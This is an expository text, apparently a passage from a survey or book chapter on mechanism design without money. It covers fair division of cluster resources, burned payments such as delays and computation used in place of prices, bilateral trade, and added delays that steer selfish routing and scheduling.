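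Parkes and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a better factor for every number of users if it has any one of these properties: it is strategyproof, it has the share guarantee, or it leaves nobody preferring another user's share. They reasonably take this as a defence of DRF, since the division with the largest total in this example gives 98 of the 100 users nothing.

A more serious alternative is the proportionally fair division, which maximises the product of the users' values. In the example with 9 CPUs and 18 GB, it uses up both resources and gives Ann 4.09 tasks and Bill 1.64. But it is not strategyproof. Ghodsi and colleagues point out that if Bill claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, he gets more of both resources and can run 1.8 tasks, while Ann's total falls to 3.6.

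This lie is risky if Bill doesn't know who else is using the cluster. If 20 users like Ann are present, memory runs out before the processors do, and an honest Bill can run 0.86 tasks. If he claims 2 GB per task, he can run only 0.43. If the only other user has the same needs as Bill, the lie changes nothing. In analysis and simulations of clusters where jobs arrive and finish at random, strategyproofness mattered little, and proportional fairness balanced efficiency and fairness clearly better than DRF.

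This argument is weaker for a cluster where the same teams run the same jobs every night. There, Bill can learn what his colleagues need, try different claims and keep the one that works best.

### Withholding part of each share

The Partial Allocation rule of Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, which keeps two agents honest by discarding part of the proportionally fair division, also works for larger groups. The general version has three steps:

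1. Find the proportionally fair division.
2. For each user, calculate the product of the other users' values in this division, and the largest that product could be if the user were absent.
3. Let the user keep the first number divided by the second as a fraction of their share, and leave the rest unused.

In the example with 9 CPUs and 18 GB, Bill could run 3 tasks without Ann but runs 1.64 with her, so Ann keeps 1.64/3, or 55%, of her share. Ann could run 4.5 tasks without Bill but runs 4.09 with him, so Bill keeps 4.09/4.5, or 91%, of his share.

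As with two agents, honesty is best because each user's final value is the product of everyone's values divided by a number that the user cannot influence.

The guarantee that each user keeps at least 1/e (about 37%) of their proportionally fair value follows from a property of that division: no change to it can make the users' percentage gains and losses add up to more than zero. If Ann leaves, she loses 100%, so the other users' gains add up to at most 100%. With n − 1 other users, the product of their values grows most when they gain equally, and then it grows by a factor of

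(1 + 1/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹,

which is 2 for two users and never reaches e ≈ 2.72. Ann's share therefore shrinks by less than a factor of e.

The guarantee also holds for many kinds of preferences that DRF does not cover, including those of agents who value each good separately. But Partial Allocation can be a poor choice when agents need goods in fixed proportions.

| Rule | Ann's tasks | Bill's tasks | Strategyproof? |
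|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cluster each | 2.25 | 1.50 | yes |
| DRF | 3.00 | 2.00 | yes |
| Proportional fairness | 4.09 | 1.64 | no |
| Partial Allocation | 2.23 | 1.49 | yes |

Here both users would be better off with half the cluster each than under Partial Allocation, and much better off under DRF.

The comparison changes when many users compete for one resource and few for another. Suppose Ann's tasks need processors and a trace of memory, while 100 other users need memory and a trace of processor time. Under DRF, everyone gets about 1% of their dominant resource. Memory then runs out, and about 99% of the processors sit idle because Ann can't use them without a little more memory. Under Partial Allocation, Ann gets nearly all the processors, because her absence would hardly help anyone else. Each of the others gets about 0.37% of the memory instead of 1%, which leaves about 63% of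 the memory idle.

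## How can wasted service take the place of money?

Partial Allocation keeps users honest by leaving part of their shares idle. Hartline and Roughgarden built a general theory on the same principle in 2008. Almost any computer system can degrade its own service. A router can drop or delay packets, a scheduler can hold back a job, and a mail system can demand pointless computation from senders. These losses act as burned payments, which discourage exaggeration as a price would but benefit nobody.

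With transfers, the designer's natural aim is to maximise surplus. Burned payments are lost, so the designer instead maximises *residual surplus*, the value users get minus everything they burn. If user i has value vᵢ, is served with probability xᵢ and burns pᵢ, the residual surplus is the sum of vᵢxᵢ − pᵢ over all users.

Many services outside computing also use waste in place of money. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2026) describes queues, forms and delays as *ordeals*, in which people prove that they want something by wasting time or effort.

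### Auction or lottery?

When Ann valued a slot at 10 and Bill at 4, a coin toss left more value than a second-price auction that collected the price as delay. In general, if the higher value is v₁ and the lower is v₂, the auction leaves v₁ − v₂ and the coin toss leaves (v₁ + v₂)/2 on average. The coin toss is better exactly when v₁ is less than 3v₂.

| Ann's value | Bill's value | Burned auction | Lottery |
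|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The operator cannot wait for the reports and then run whichever rule leaves more total value, because people could gain by lying. If Ann's value is 10 and the other value is 4, the operator would run the lottery, which is worth 5 to Ann on average. But if she reports 13, the operator runs the auction, and she gets the slot after a delay that reduces her value by 4, leaving her with 6. The operator therefore has to choose a rule before seeing the reports, and the best choice depends on which values are likely.

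### The best rule when the operator knows the distribution

Suppose each user's value is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the operator knows the distribution but not the draws. Let F(v) be the probability that a value is at most v, and f(v) the density at v. Let x(v) be the probability that a user with value v gets a slot, averaged over the other users' values.

By Myerson's formula, a user with value v must burn v · x(v) − ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz for honesty to be worthwhile, where x(z) is the chance of service for a user who reports z. The user's net benefit is therefore ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz, which depends on the chances the rule gives to users with lower values. If those chances are good, a user with a high value could do well by reporting a low one, so the rule cannot make that user burn much for reporting honestly.

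To find the average benefit, consider how much the chance x(z) contributes. It adds to the benefit of every user whose value is above z, and a fraction 1 − F(z) of users are in that group. The average is therefore ∫ x(z)(1 − F(z)) dz, which is the same as

average benefit = average of x(v) · (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The operator should give the slots to the users with the highest values of (1 − F(v))/f(v), as long as users still have a reason to report honestly.

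The score is one divided by the *hazard rate*. If a price rises slowly from zero, the hazard rate at v is the rate at which users still willing to pay drop out as the price passes v. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the hazard rate rises with v. A tenth of the remaining users drop out when the price goes from 1 to 1.1, and half drop out when it goes from 1.8 to 1.9. With an exponential distribution, the hazard rate is constant.

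The hazard rate falls when the distribution has a long tail of rare, very high values. For example, suppose the probability that a user's value exceeds v is 1/(1 + v/2)³. About a tenth of the remaining users drop out as the price rises from 1 to 1.1, but only about 2.5% do as it rises from 10 to 10.1.

If the hazard rate falls as value rises, users with higher values have higher scores. The operator should then give the slots to the users who report the highest values, as in a second-price auction. With k slots, each winner burns an amount equal to the (k + 1)th highest reported value.

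If the hazard rate rises with the value, users with the lowest values have the highest scores. In the example with values between 0 and 2, the score is 2 − v. But no truthful rule can give users with low values a better chance of a slot than users with high values. An extra chance of a slot is worth more to a user with a high value, so if a user with a low value accepts the terms for it, a user with a high value will want them too.

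Hartline and Roughgarden solve this with Myerson's technique of *ironing*. Wherever the score falls as the value rises, the operator replaces it with an average over a stretch of values and treats all users in that stretch alike. If the hazard rate rises throughout, the stretch includes every user, and the averaged score equals the mean value. All users then tie, so a lottery is optimal.

If the hazard rate rises over some values and falls over others, the best rule combines a lottery among users with similar values with priority for users with much higher values. Suppose that ordinary traffic is worth between 0 and 2, with all values equally likely, but that each user has a 1% chance of an emergency worth 100. Under the best rule, users report only "ordinary" or "urgent".

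With ten users and no urgent reports, the operator assigns the slot by lottery, and the winner burns nothing. If one user reports an emergency, that user gets the slot and burns 1.8. This is just enough to deter ordinary users, because claiming an emergency raises their chance of getting the slot from 1/10 to 1, and the extra 9/10 is worth at most 1.8 to them. If several users report emergencies, the operator draws one of them at random, and that user burns 2.

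The table shows the average residual surplus for ten users and one slot. The second column shows what a second-price auction would achieve if the operator could collect the price as money.

| Distribution of values | With transfers | Lottery | Burned auction | Best burning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 2 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 (lottery) |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 (either) |
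| Long tail, mean 1 | 3.90 | 1.00 | 1.97 | 1.97 (auction) |
| Ordinary traffic and rare emergencies | 11.21 | 1.99 | 9.14 | 10.29 (two reports) |

Burning gains nothing in the first two rows, so an operator who knows only that ten users want one slot cannot tell whether delaying traffic is worthwhile. That depends on whether a few users might need the slot far more than the rest.

The method also works when users differ in ways the operator can see. The operator computes each user's score from that user's distribution and picks the feasible set of users with the highest total score. In a network, a feasible set might be users whose paths don't overlap. If every distribution has a rising hazard rate, each user's averaged score is their mean value, so the operator should serve the feasible set with the highest total mean, without asking for reports.

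### Who burns, and when

The operator has some choice about how users burn their payments. By a standard result in auction theory, bidders pay the same on average in auctions with the same winners, as long as a bidder with a value of zero pays nothing. Hartline and Roughgarden note that this also holds for burned payments. The operator can therefore use an *all-pay auction*, in which everyone burns their bid, even if they lose.

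A queue is a familiar example, since everyone who waits loses time whether or not they are served. Suppose two users' values are drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. In a second-price auction, the winner burns 0.5 on average and the loser burns nothing. In the equilibrium of an all-pay auction, each user burns 0.25 on average, so the total is also 0.5.

All-pay rules suit networks because they need only one step. A user can attach proof of some computation to each packet, and the router can forward the packets with the most computation and drop the others. With a second-price rule, the router would have to collect bids, announce winners and then impose the losses.

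The theory also applies to cartels of bidders who cannot pay each other. Whatever they pay the auctioneer is wasted from the cartel's point of view, so its best strategy is the best burning rule. When the hazard rate rises, that rule is to choose a winner without regard to value.

### How much value does burning lose?

The exponential distribution shows that the loss can be large. Its score is always 1, so the average residual surplus of any honest rule is at most the number of slots, k. The k highest of n values add up, on average, to

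k · (1 + 1/(k + 1) + 1/(k + 2) + … + 1/n),

which grows like k(1 + log(n/k)). If a rule keeps at most k on average when the best possible average is this large, then for some set of values it keeps no more than the corresponding share. With ten users and one slot, the highest value averages 2.93, so no burning rule can guarantee more than 1/2.93, or about 34%, of the full surplus.

Hartline and Roughgarden also give a simple rule that achieves a share of this order for every set of values. Suppose eight users want one slot and their values are 100, 40, 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The operator picks one of four lotteries at random, open to the one, two, four or eight users with the highest values. The winner burns an amount equal to the highest value among the users left out.

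| Users in the lottery | Winner burns | Average residual surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Top 2 | 20 | 50 |
| Top 4 | 5 | 37.5 |
| All 8 | 0 | 22.6 |

The average over the four is 42.5. Truthful reporting is best in each lottery because a user's report can affect whether they enter but not how much they burn if they win.

The proof finds a minimum for each lottery's average residual surplus. In the lottery for the top four, the winner is one of the top two half the time, and both of their values are at least 20, the third highest. The average residual surplus is therefore at least half of 20 − 5. The other lotteries similarly yield at least half of 100 − 40, half of 40 − 20 and half of 5 − 0. The four amounts add up to half of 100, because every price except the last, which is 0, cancels. Since the operator picks each lottery a quarter of the time, the rule always keeps at least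 an eighth of the highest value. With n users and k slots, the same argument guarantees a share of 1/(2 + 2 log₂(n/k)).

Goldner, Lundy and Tsilivis (2026), in *A Constant-Factor Approximation to Multidimensional Consumer Utility*, report a proof by Ezra that the best possible guarantee for one slot is 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). The exponential distribution is therefore the worst case.

| Users competing for one slot | Best guarantee with burned payments | Best guarantee without payments |
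|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 34% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 0.1% |

Hartline and Roughgarden conclude that replacing transfers with burned payments loses relatively little surplus. That is fair if the alternative is no payments at all, but with ten users a burning rule can still lose two thirds of the surplus. When users' values are exponentially distributed, which is the case that sets this limit, a lottery does just as well as burning.

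### When the operator doesn't know the distribution

For two users and one slot, Hartline and Roughgarden suggest running the burned auction with probability 1/3 and the lottery with probability 2/3. The average residual surplus is

⅓(v₁ − v₂) + ⅔ · (v₁ + v₂)/2 = ⅔v₁,

so the rule always keeps exactly two thirds of the higher value. No rule can guarantee more, because the higher of two exponential values averages 1.5 and an honest rule keeps at most 1.

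Burning rules often cannot come close to the full surplus, so Hartline and Roughgarden also compare them with a lower benchmark. This benchmark is the most that a rule could keep if it treated users alike and were optimal for some distribution. With two users, it is the larger of v₁ − v₂ and (v₁ + v₂)/2.

They concluded that no rule could always come within a factor of less than 4/3 of this benchmark. The rule above comes within a factor of 3/2, and they did not resolve the gap between the two factors. But their calculation of 4/3 uses v₁ − v₂/2 as the auction's residual surplus, which should be v₁ − v₂. With the correct formula, the benchmark averages 5/4 for two exponential values, so the lower bound is 5/4.

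The gap has since closed, because the following rule always keeps exactly 4/5 of the benchmark:

- If one value is more than three times the other, the user with the higher value gets the slot with probability 4/5 and burns 5/4 of the lower value. Otherwise the other user gets it and burns nothing.
- If the values are closer than that, the operator tosses a coin, and the winner burns a fifth of the loser's value.

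With values of 10 and 4, Ann and Bill each win half the time. Ann burns 0.8 when she wins and Bill burns 2 when he wins, so the residual surplus averages 5.6, which is 4/5 of the lottery's 7. These small burns stop the users from exaggerating to get into the first case. If Ann reports 13, her chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 4/5, but she burns 5 when she wins, so her average benefit drops from 4.6 to 4.

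The 4/5 rule has the better guarantee, but it isn't always the better choice. With values of 10 and 4, it keeps 5.6, while the simple mixture of auction and lottery keeps 6.67. The 4/5 rule does better when the values are almost equal or one of them is close to zero.

For more users, Hartline and Roughgarden borrow a method from market research. They split the users at random into two groups and use one group's reports to find the best price for a lottery open only to users who value a slot at more than that price. In the other group, they run this lottery half the time and a burned auction the other half. No user's own report affects what they burn if they win, because the lottery price comes from the other group's reports, and each auction winner burns the highest value among the losers in the same group. The method guarantees a fixed share of the benchmark for any number of users, but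 Hartline and Roughgarden doubted that this share could be as large as a tenth. With one slot and up to about 12,000 users, Ezra's guarantee is stronger, since it is at least a tenth of even the full surplus.

### The operator must know what a delay costs each user

These results assume that the operator knows how much each user loses from a given amount of delay or computation, and that the operator can impose a loss of any size. The loss from the same delay or computation can differ between users, but it must be public.

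Suppose Ann and Bill want the same slot. It is worth 10 to Ann, who loses 1 for each minute of delay, and 4 to Bill, who loses only 0.1. If the operator runs an auction in minutes, Ann bids 10 and Bill bids 40. Bill wins and waits the 10 minutes Ann bid, so the residual surplus is 4 − 1 = 3, while a lottery would have yielded 7 on average. An operator who knew how much each user loses per minute could convert the bids and give Ann the slot after a delay of 4 minutes, which would leave 6. Without that knowledge, the operator cannot tell a user with a valuable job from one who doesn't mind waiting.

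Some kinds of degradation cannot work as a payment. Suppose that dropping half of any user's packets halves the value of the slot to that user. A guaranteed slot with half the packets missing is then worth 5 to Ann and 2 to Bill, the same as an even chance of a perfect slot. All users would rank the operator's offers the same way, so their choices wouldn't show who needs the slot more. To work like a price, a loss has to be the same amount however much the user values the service. Delay comes closer to this when the user is paying staff by the hour to wait for a result than when the result itself loses value with time.

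Hartline and Roughgarden acknowledge that in networks the operator may not know these costs. If the operator doesn't, each user has two pieces of private information, and very few positive results exist for such problems.

### Many outcomes and many goods

Burned payments can also help a group choose a common outcome. *Efficient Money Burning in General Domains* (Fotakis, Tsipras and colleagues, 2016) studies agents who may place any values on m possible outcomes. It gives truthful randomized rules under which total value minus payments is at least a share of order 1/log m of the maximum total value. One of these rules also keeps total value before payments within a constant factor of that maximum.

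Ezra's guarantee applies here too and depends only on the number of agents. For the five networks that had to agree on a configuration, it is 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 44% of the best total. Without payments, drawing a random ballot guarantees only a fifth, because each network has a one-in-five chance of getting its favourite. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out this improvement, for the same reason that it doesn't rule out VCG.

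When users want different goods, asking for their favourites already reduces competition. In 2024 Goldner and Lundy studied n users who each want one of m goods and whose values come from the same distribution. Their rule asks each user for their favourite and then sells each good separately. It loses a factor of order 1 + log(n/m) compared with the full surplus, so the loss is bounded by a constant factor when there are about as many goods as users.

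Goldner and colleagues also describe a rule that runs VCG as if there were several copies of each good, then draws lots for the real goods. The imagined copies reduce competition, which lowers the payments. With one slot treated as four, the rule gives the lottery for the top four users in the table above.

Two papers from late 2026 compare simple rules with the best burning rule rather than with the full surplus. In both, the designer knows the distributions of values, which are independent across users and goods. Both papers split a user's benefit into a steady part and a variable part by drawing two independent versions of the user's values. The steady part is the average of the smaller of the two benefits, and the variable part is half the average gap between them.

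For example, if a user gains 1 every day, the whole benefit is steady, and a free lottery or a fixed budget can provide it. If a user gains 1,000 on one day in a thousand and nothing otherwise, the average is also 1, but the steady part is only 0.001. The rule then needs a way to identify that day, which burned payments can provide.

Goldner and colleagues apply this to users who each want one item. Their rule offers each user either a list of items with burned prices or a list of free chances, and the user picks a favourite. If several users pick the same item, the rule draws lots so that every item is equally easy to get and nobody has a reason to avoid a popular one. Cai and colleagues let users want several items, as long as each item adds less value the more a user already has. They use either a separate burned auction for each item or play money. With play money, each user spreads a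 fixed budget over the items and wins each with a chance proportional to the amount placed on it.

| What users want | Rules compared | Guaranteed share of the best burning rule |
|---|---|---|
| One item each | Burned prices or free chances | 17.6% |
| One item each, all values from the same distribution | Burned prices or free chances | 31.6% |
| Several items, each adding less than the last | Separate auctions or play money | 26% |
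| Several items with values that simply add up | Separate auctions or play money | 33% |

These guarantees apply to whichever of the two rules does better in a given situation. Cai and colleagues show that either rule alone can fail almost completely. Play money reveals which items a user likes most, but not whether the user needs anything urgently today, since the budget is the same every day. With a single item, all users spend their whole budget on it, so it is allocated by lottery. Separate auctions can detect urgency, but they may waste most of the value when there are many items with roughly exponential values. In that case, a budget can sort out who wants what without waste.

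### Burning money in a trade between two parties

So far the operator has owned the goods. In a trade, the seller also has a private value and can lie about it. Suppose Ann owns a slot that Bill may want to buy. Money can change hands here, and the rule could also charge Bill more than it pays Ann and burn the difference.

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under mild conditions, no incentive-compatible rule can make a trade happen exactly when Bill values the slot more than Ann does, unless an outsider subsidises it. Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades must fail, and burning money might conceivably allow a few of them.

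If the rule only has to be incentive-compatible and the values are independent, burning money never helps. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, cite proofs that a designer can turn any such rule into one that makes the same trades and passes all the money to the seller, without reducing what the traders gain on average. Manea and Maskin (2023), in *Withholding and damage in Bayesian trade mechanisms*, show for discrete values that neither withholding the good from both traders nor damaging it for the buyer helps, but damaging it for the seller sometimes does.

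Strategyproof rules are more restricted. If all of Bill's payment goes to Ann, such a rule can only set a price, possibly at random, without using their reports, and let them trade if both accept. Suppose Ann's value is usually 0 or just above 5, and Bill's is just below 5 or 10, with all four combinations equally likely. A price of 4 allows both trades in which Ann's value is 0, for an average gain of about (5 + 10)/4 = 3.75. A price of 6 allows both trades in which Bill's value is 10, for the same average gain. No price allows all three worthwhile trades.

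Burning cannot fix this for a deterministic rule. If the rule traded in all three cases, Bill's price when Ann reports 0 would have to be below 5, because he accepts it even when his value is just below 5. Similarly, Ann would have to receive more than 5 whenever Bill reports 10. So when Ann reports 0 and Bill reports 10, the rule would pay Ann more than it collects from Bill. Babaioff and colleagues prove that deterministic strategyproof rules never benefit from burning.

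Random rules can, because the rule can charge Bill extra for a higher chance of trading. The following example uses the kind of rule that Babaioff and colleagues construct. It rounds Ann's report up and Bill's down to one of the steps 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10. (Ann's steps are a hair higher and Bill's a hair lower, so that "just above 5" counts as 5 for her and "just below 5" counts as 5 for him.) They trade with a probability of about 60% if Bill's step is one or two above Ann's, 80% if it is three above, and 100% if it is four above. Myerson's formula then gives approximately these payments:

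| Ann's value | Bill's value | Chance of trade | Bill pays | Ann receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | just below 5 | 60% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| just above 5 | 10 | 60% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 60% | 2.5 | 0 |

The average gain is now about (3 + 3 + 10)/4 = 4, compared with 3.75 for the best fixed price. The rule burns money only when the traders' steps are next to each other, as in the last row, which almost never happens in this example. The last row is still necessary because honesty has to be the best choice for every value the traders might have.

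With more steps and suitable distributions, the advantage over fixed prices grows without limit, and each trader benefits individually. But Babaioff and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee any fixed share of the possible gains from trade, even with burning and even if the burned money counts as a gain. Incentive-compatible rules that burn nothing can always achieve at least half, so burning is useful mainly to a designer who insists on strategyproofness because the traders' beliefs about each other are unreliable.

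The improvement also looks smaller if the designer counts the value Ann gets from a slot she keeps. When values are independent, the best fixed price already achieves about 73.8% of the highest possible total by that measure, so burning can raise the total by at most about 35.5%.

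## When does adding delay lead users to better routes and machines?

So far, the operator has used burned payments to learn how much each user values a service, and has then decided who gets it. But drivers often choose their own roads, and job owners their own machines. In those cases, the operator can only slow some of the options down. Added delay can help all users finish sooner if it changes their choices and few of them experience it.

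### A delay that achieves nothing

Suppose a large number of drivers travel from one town to another, and each is too small a part of the traffic to affect anyone else's journey. (Packets choosing between links fit the same model.) A wide road always takes 1 hour. A narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide road. In equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road and needs 1 hour. If half the drivers used each road, the average would be

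½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = ¾ of an hour.

The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that it is never higher in a network with linear delays, where a road carrying x units of traffic takes ax + b hours to travel.

The standard remedy in economics is the *marginal-cost charge*, which charges each driver for the extra delay they cause to others on the same road. When half the drivers use the narrow road, this charge is worth half an hour. Half an hour of travel plus the charge then equals the loss on the wide road, so an even split is an equilibrium. If the charge is money and the operator refunds it to all drivers equally, the average loss is ¾ of an hour. If the charge is a delay, every driver still loses a full hour.

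### Braess's paradox

A fixed delay can help in other networks. Suppose drivers go from A to D, either through B or through C. The roads from A to B and from C to D are narrow and take x hours. The roads from B to D and from A to C always take 1 hour. A shortcut from B to C takes no time.

In equilibrium, everyone drives A–B–C–D and needs 2 hours. Nobody gains by leaving the shortcut, because each wide road takes as long as the crowded narrow road it would replace. Suppose the operator slows the shortcut by half an hour. If half the drivers go through B, half go through C, and nobody takes the shortcut, each needs ½ + 1 = 1½ hours. A driver who switched to the shortcut would need ½ + ½ + ½ = 1½ hours, which is no better. The added delay therefore cuts everyone's journey from 2 hours to 1½.

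This is Braess's paradox, which Dietrich Braess described in 1968. It also explains why a free connecting road slowed the 200 travellers in the earlier example.

Marginal-cost charges would not have achieved this. In this network, they add half an hour of delay to each narrow road. The drivers split evenly and travel for 1½ hours, but each also spends the added half hour, for a total of 2 hours.

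### What fixed charges can and cannot do

*How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) proves that marginal-cost charges that nobody gets back never leave drivers better off than no charges in any network with linear delays and a single origin and destination.

If a road with delay ax + b carries f units of traffic in the best arrangement, its charge is af, so using it costs a driver 2af + b in total. Drivers would face the same costs without charges if each road's delay were 2ax + b. On such roads, half the traffic would cause the same delays as the full traffic does on the real roads, and adding the other half cannot make the journey shorter. The drivers' cost with charges is therefore at least as high as without them.

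Other fixed charges can help, as the slowed shortcut shows, but with linear delays they never reduce total delay, including the charges, by more than a factor of 4/3. At best, charges lead drivers to the arrangement with the least total delay without adding any delay themselves, and the price of anarchy limits how much better that arrangement is than the one drivers reach without charges. Braess's network reaches this limit, since its delay falls from 2 to 1½, a factor of 4/3.

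With linear delays, an operator can do as well by closing roads as by charging for them. Suppose the best set of charges includes one on a road that drivers use. A small change in this charge changes everyone's cost in proportion. If lowering the charge raised that cost, raising the charge would reduce it, and the charges would not have been the best. The operator can therefore lower the charge without raising anyone's cost.

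Without the restriction to linear delays, charges can reduce the cost by a factor of up to n/2 in a network with n junctions, and they can beat road closures by the same factor. For example, suppose two units of traffic use Braess's network, with these delays:

- The roads A–B and C–D take no time with up to 1½ units of traffic, and 1 hour with 2 units.
- The roads B–D and A–C take 1 hour with up to half a unit, and 2 hours with noticeably more.
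- The shortcut takes no time.

If the operator does nothing, everyone uses the shortcut and needs 2 hours. Closing the shortcut does not help, because at least one unit of traffic must then use B–D or A–C, which takes 2 hours. But if the operator slows the shortcut by 1 hour, one unit uses it and half a unit takes each of the other routes. Everyone then needs 1 hour, including the half of drivers who wait through the added delay.

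Finding good charges is computationally hard. With linear delays, journeys without charges take at most 4/3 times as long as with the best charges, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP. Cole and colleagues prove the hardness result with networks in which the right charges cut the journey from 2 hours to 1½ if two routes between given points can avoid meeting at any junction. Otherwise, no charges get it below 2 hours. Deciding whether such routes exist is a well-known hard problem.

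### Delays that depend on traffic

A fixed charge doesn't help in the example of two towns joined by a narrow and a wide road. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga, 2012) instead lets the added delay depend on how many drivers use the road. The narrow road takes its normal time until it carries half a unit of traffic, and any more traffic would make its travel time infinite. With one unit of traffic, half the drivers take each road. Drivers on the wide road would like to switch, but that would trigger the delay. The average travel time is ¾ of an hour, the best possible, and no driver experiences the added delay.

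The jump is essential. If the delay on each road rose smoothly, all roads in use would take equally long in equilibrium, since drivers would otherwise move to the faster ones. At least one of these roads would carry at least as much traffic as before the delays were added. That road would take at least as long as everyone's old journey, and so would the other roads in use. With a jump, the narrow road can stay faster than the wide one without attracting more drivers.

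The limit of half a unit works for any amount of traffic, so the operator doesn't need to know how many drivers will turn up. This is harder to achieve if the wide road also slows down as it fills. Suppose it takes 1 + x/5 hours when it carries x units of traffic. The table gives average journey times in hours for two rules. The first caps the narrow road at half a unit of traffic. The second makes the narrow road take 1.66 hours while it carries between 0.89 and 1.66 units, and its normal time otherwise.

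| Units of traffic | Best possible | No added delay | Cap | Temporary slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 17.50 | 17.50 | 20.80 | 17.50 |

The cap works almost perfectly in light traffic, but in heavy traffic it does harm by leaving the narrow road almost empty. The temporary slowdown pushes drivers onto the wide road early and then lets the narrow road fill up.

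For two roads with linear delays, using a cap only where the second road's delay grows much more slowly with traffic than the first's guarantees a factor of 5/4. Temporary slowdowns lower the factor to 1.192. No rule can guarantee less than 1.191 if its delays never fall as traffic grows. For any number of roads side by side, caps keep the factor below 4/3, but the proven margin shrinks as the number of roads increases. All these factors count the added delay as part of the cost.

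The paper suggests using speed limits to impose a finite jump and access control to impose a cap. If only a fixed number of vehicles may enter per minute and more keep arriving, the queue at the entrance grows without limit.

### Planning for a forecast

An operator who knows exactly how much traffic is coming can use jumps in delay to enforce the best arrangement, but in practice the operator may have only a forecast. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks*, give a rule for parallel roads. The rule finds the best arrangement for the forecast, then raises the delay on any road that carries more than its share to match the slowest road in that arrangement.

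With linear delays, this rule is optimal if the forecast is right, and total travel time is at most twice the optimum if it is wrong. No rule that is optimal for every correct forecast can guarantee less than twice the optimum for wrong ones. Suppose one road takes x hours, the other takes just under 2 + 2x, and the forecast is one unit of traffic. The best arrangement puts almost everyone on the first road, but a few drivers use the second and need nearly 2 hours. To stop them from switching, the rule must raise the first road's travel time to nearly 2 hours as soon as it carries any more traffic. If slightly more drivers turn up than forecast, the first road exceeds that level of traffic, and everyone needs about 2 hours instead of about 1.

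Without added delays, the factor would never exceed 4/3. This rule guarantees only a factor of 2, but its outcome is optimal when the forecast is right, so it is worth using only if the forecast is reliable.

*Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to networks of any shape. With linear delays and many small users, one setting of its rule has an optimal equilibrium if the forecast is right. If the forecast is wrong, the total delay in any equilibrium is at most four times the optimum.

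They also show that a forecast may have to be exactly right. Suppose two groups, each with half a unit of traffic, share two links, P and Q, each of which takes x hours when x units of traffic use it. Everyone in the first group needs P, plus either Q or a private link that always takes 1 hour. Everyone in the second group needs Q, plus either P or a private link of the same kind. In the best arrangement, everyone uses the private links and each trip takes 1½ hours. In equilibrium, everyone uses both P and Q and each trip takes 2 hours.

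To keep users on the private links, P and Q must each take at least 1 hour as soon as they carry more than half a unit. If both groups are slightly larger than forecast, P and Q exceed that limit however users are routed. Everyone then needs at least 2 hours, and the factor returns to 4/3. In networks with a single origin and destination, the operator can avoid this by leaving one route free of jumps for any extra traffic.

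Requiring every equilibrium to be optimal when the forecast is right is also dangerous. Suppose servers P and Q each take 1 hour with one user and 2 hours with two, while server R takes 1 minute. Ann can use P or Q. Bill can use Q alone, or P and R together. Carol can use only R. The operator expects Ann and Bill, and the best arrangement for them puts Ann on P and Bill on Q.

But Ann on Q and Bill on P and R is also an equilibrium, since either of them would need 2 hours after switching, and it is only a minute worse in total. To remove this equilibrium without slowing P or Q, the operator has to make R take about an hour. Carol would then wait an hour for a one-minute service even if nobody else turned up.

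### When each user counts

In a *coordination mechanism*, the designer sets the rules for each road or machine before knowing who the users will be. How a road or machine handles its users can depend only on those users, not on who uses the others. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati introduced the idea in *Coordination Mechanisms*.

One of their results concerns n drivers who share an origin and a destination, and an operator who wants to keep the slowest journey short. The operator finds the best set of routes, counts the drivers on each road, and adds delay that makes the road extremely slow if more drivers use it. In networks built by joining smaller ones end to end or side by side, the slowest driver takes at most n times as long as in the best arrangement.

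No added delays that treat all drivers alike can guarantee a smaller factor. Suppose three drivers pass through three stages, each with a fast road and a slow road. The fast road takes no time for up to two drivers and 1 hour for three. The slow road always takes 1 hour. Ideally, the drivers take turns on the slow road and each needs 1 hour in total. But there is an equilibrium in which the same driver takes the slow road every time and needs 3 hours.

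In other networks, the caps can backfire. The paper gives an example in which four drivers all end up on a road that the operator meant for three. None of them can escape by switching routes, because every other route also contains a road that is already full.

### Letting jobs choose their machines

In scheduling, the designer chooses the order in which each machine runs its jobs. Suppose each owner of the earlier five jobs, which take 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours, now chooses one of the two identical machines and wants an early result. The job lengths are known, so owners cannot lie about them.

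When each machine runs its longest job first, short jobs can fill the gaps at the end, but ties can leave machines idle. If Ann and Bill each have a one-hour job, there are two machines, and Ann's job has priority, she finishes after one hour on either machine and may choose at random. Bill doesn't know which machine she will choose, so he may choose at random too. Half the time they choose the same machine, and the other stands idle. With m equal jobs and m machines, random choices like these make the expected makespan grow in proportion to log m / log log m, although the best schedule puts one job on each machine.

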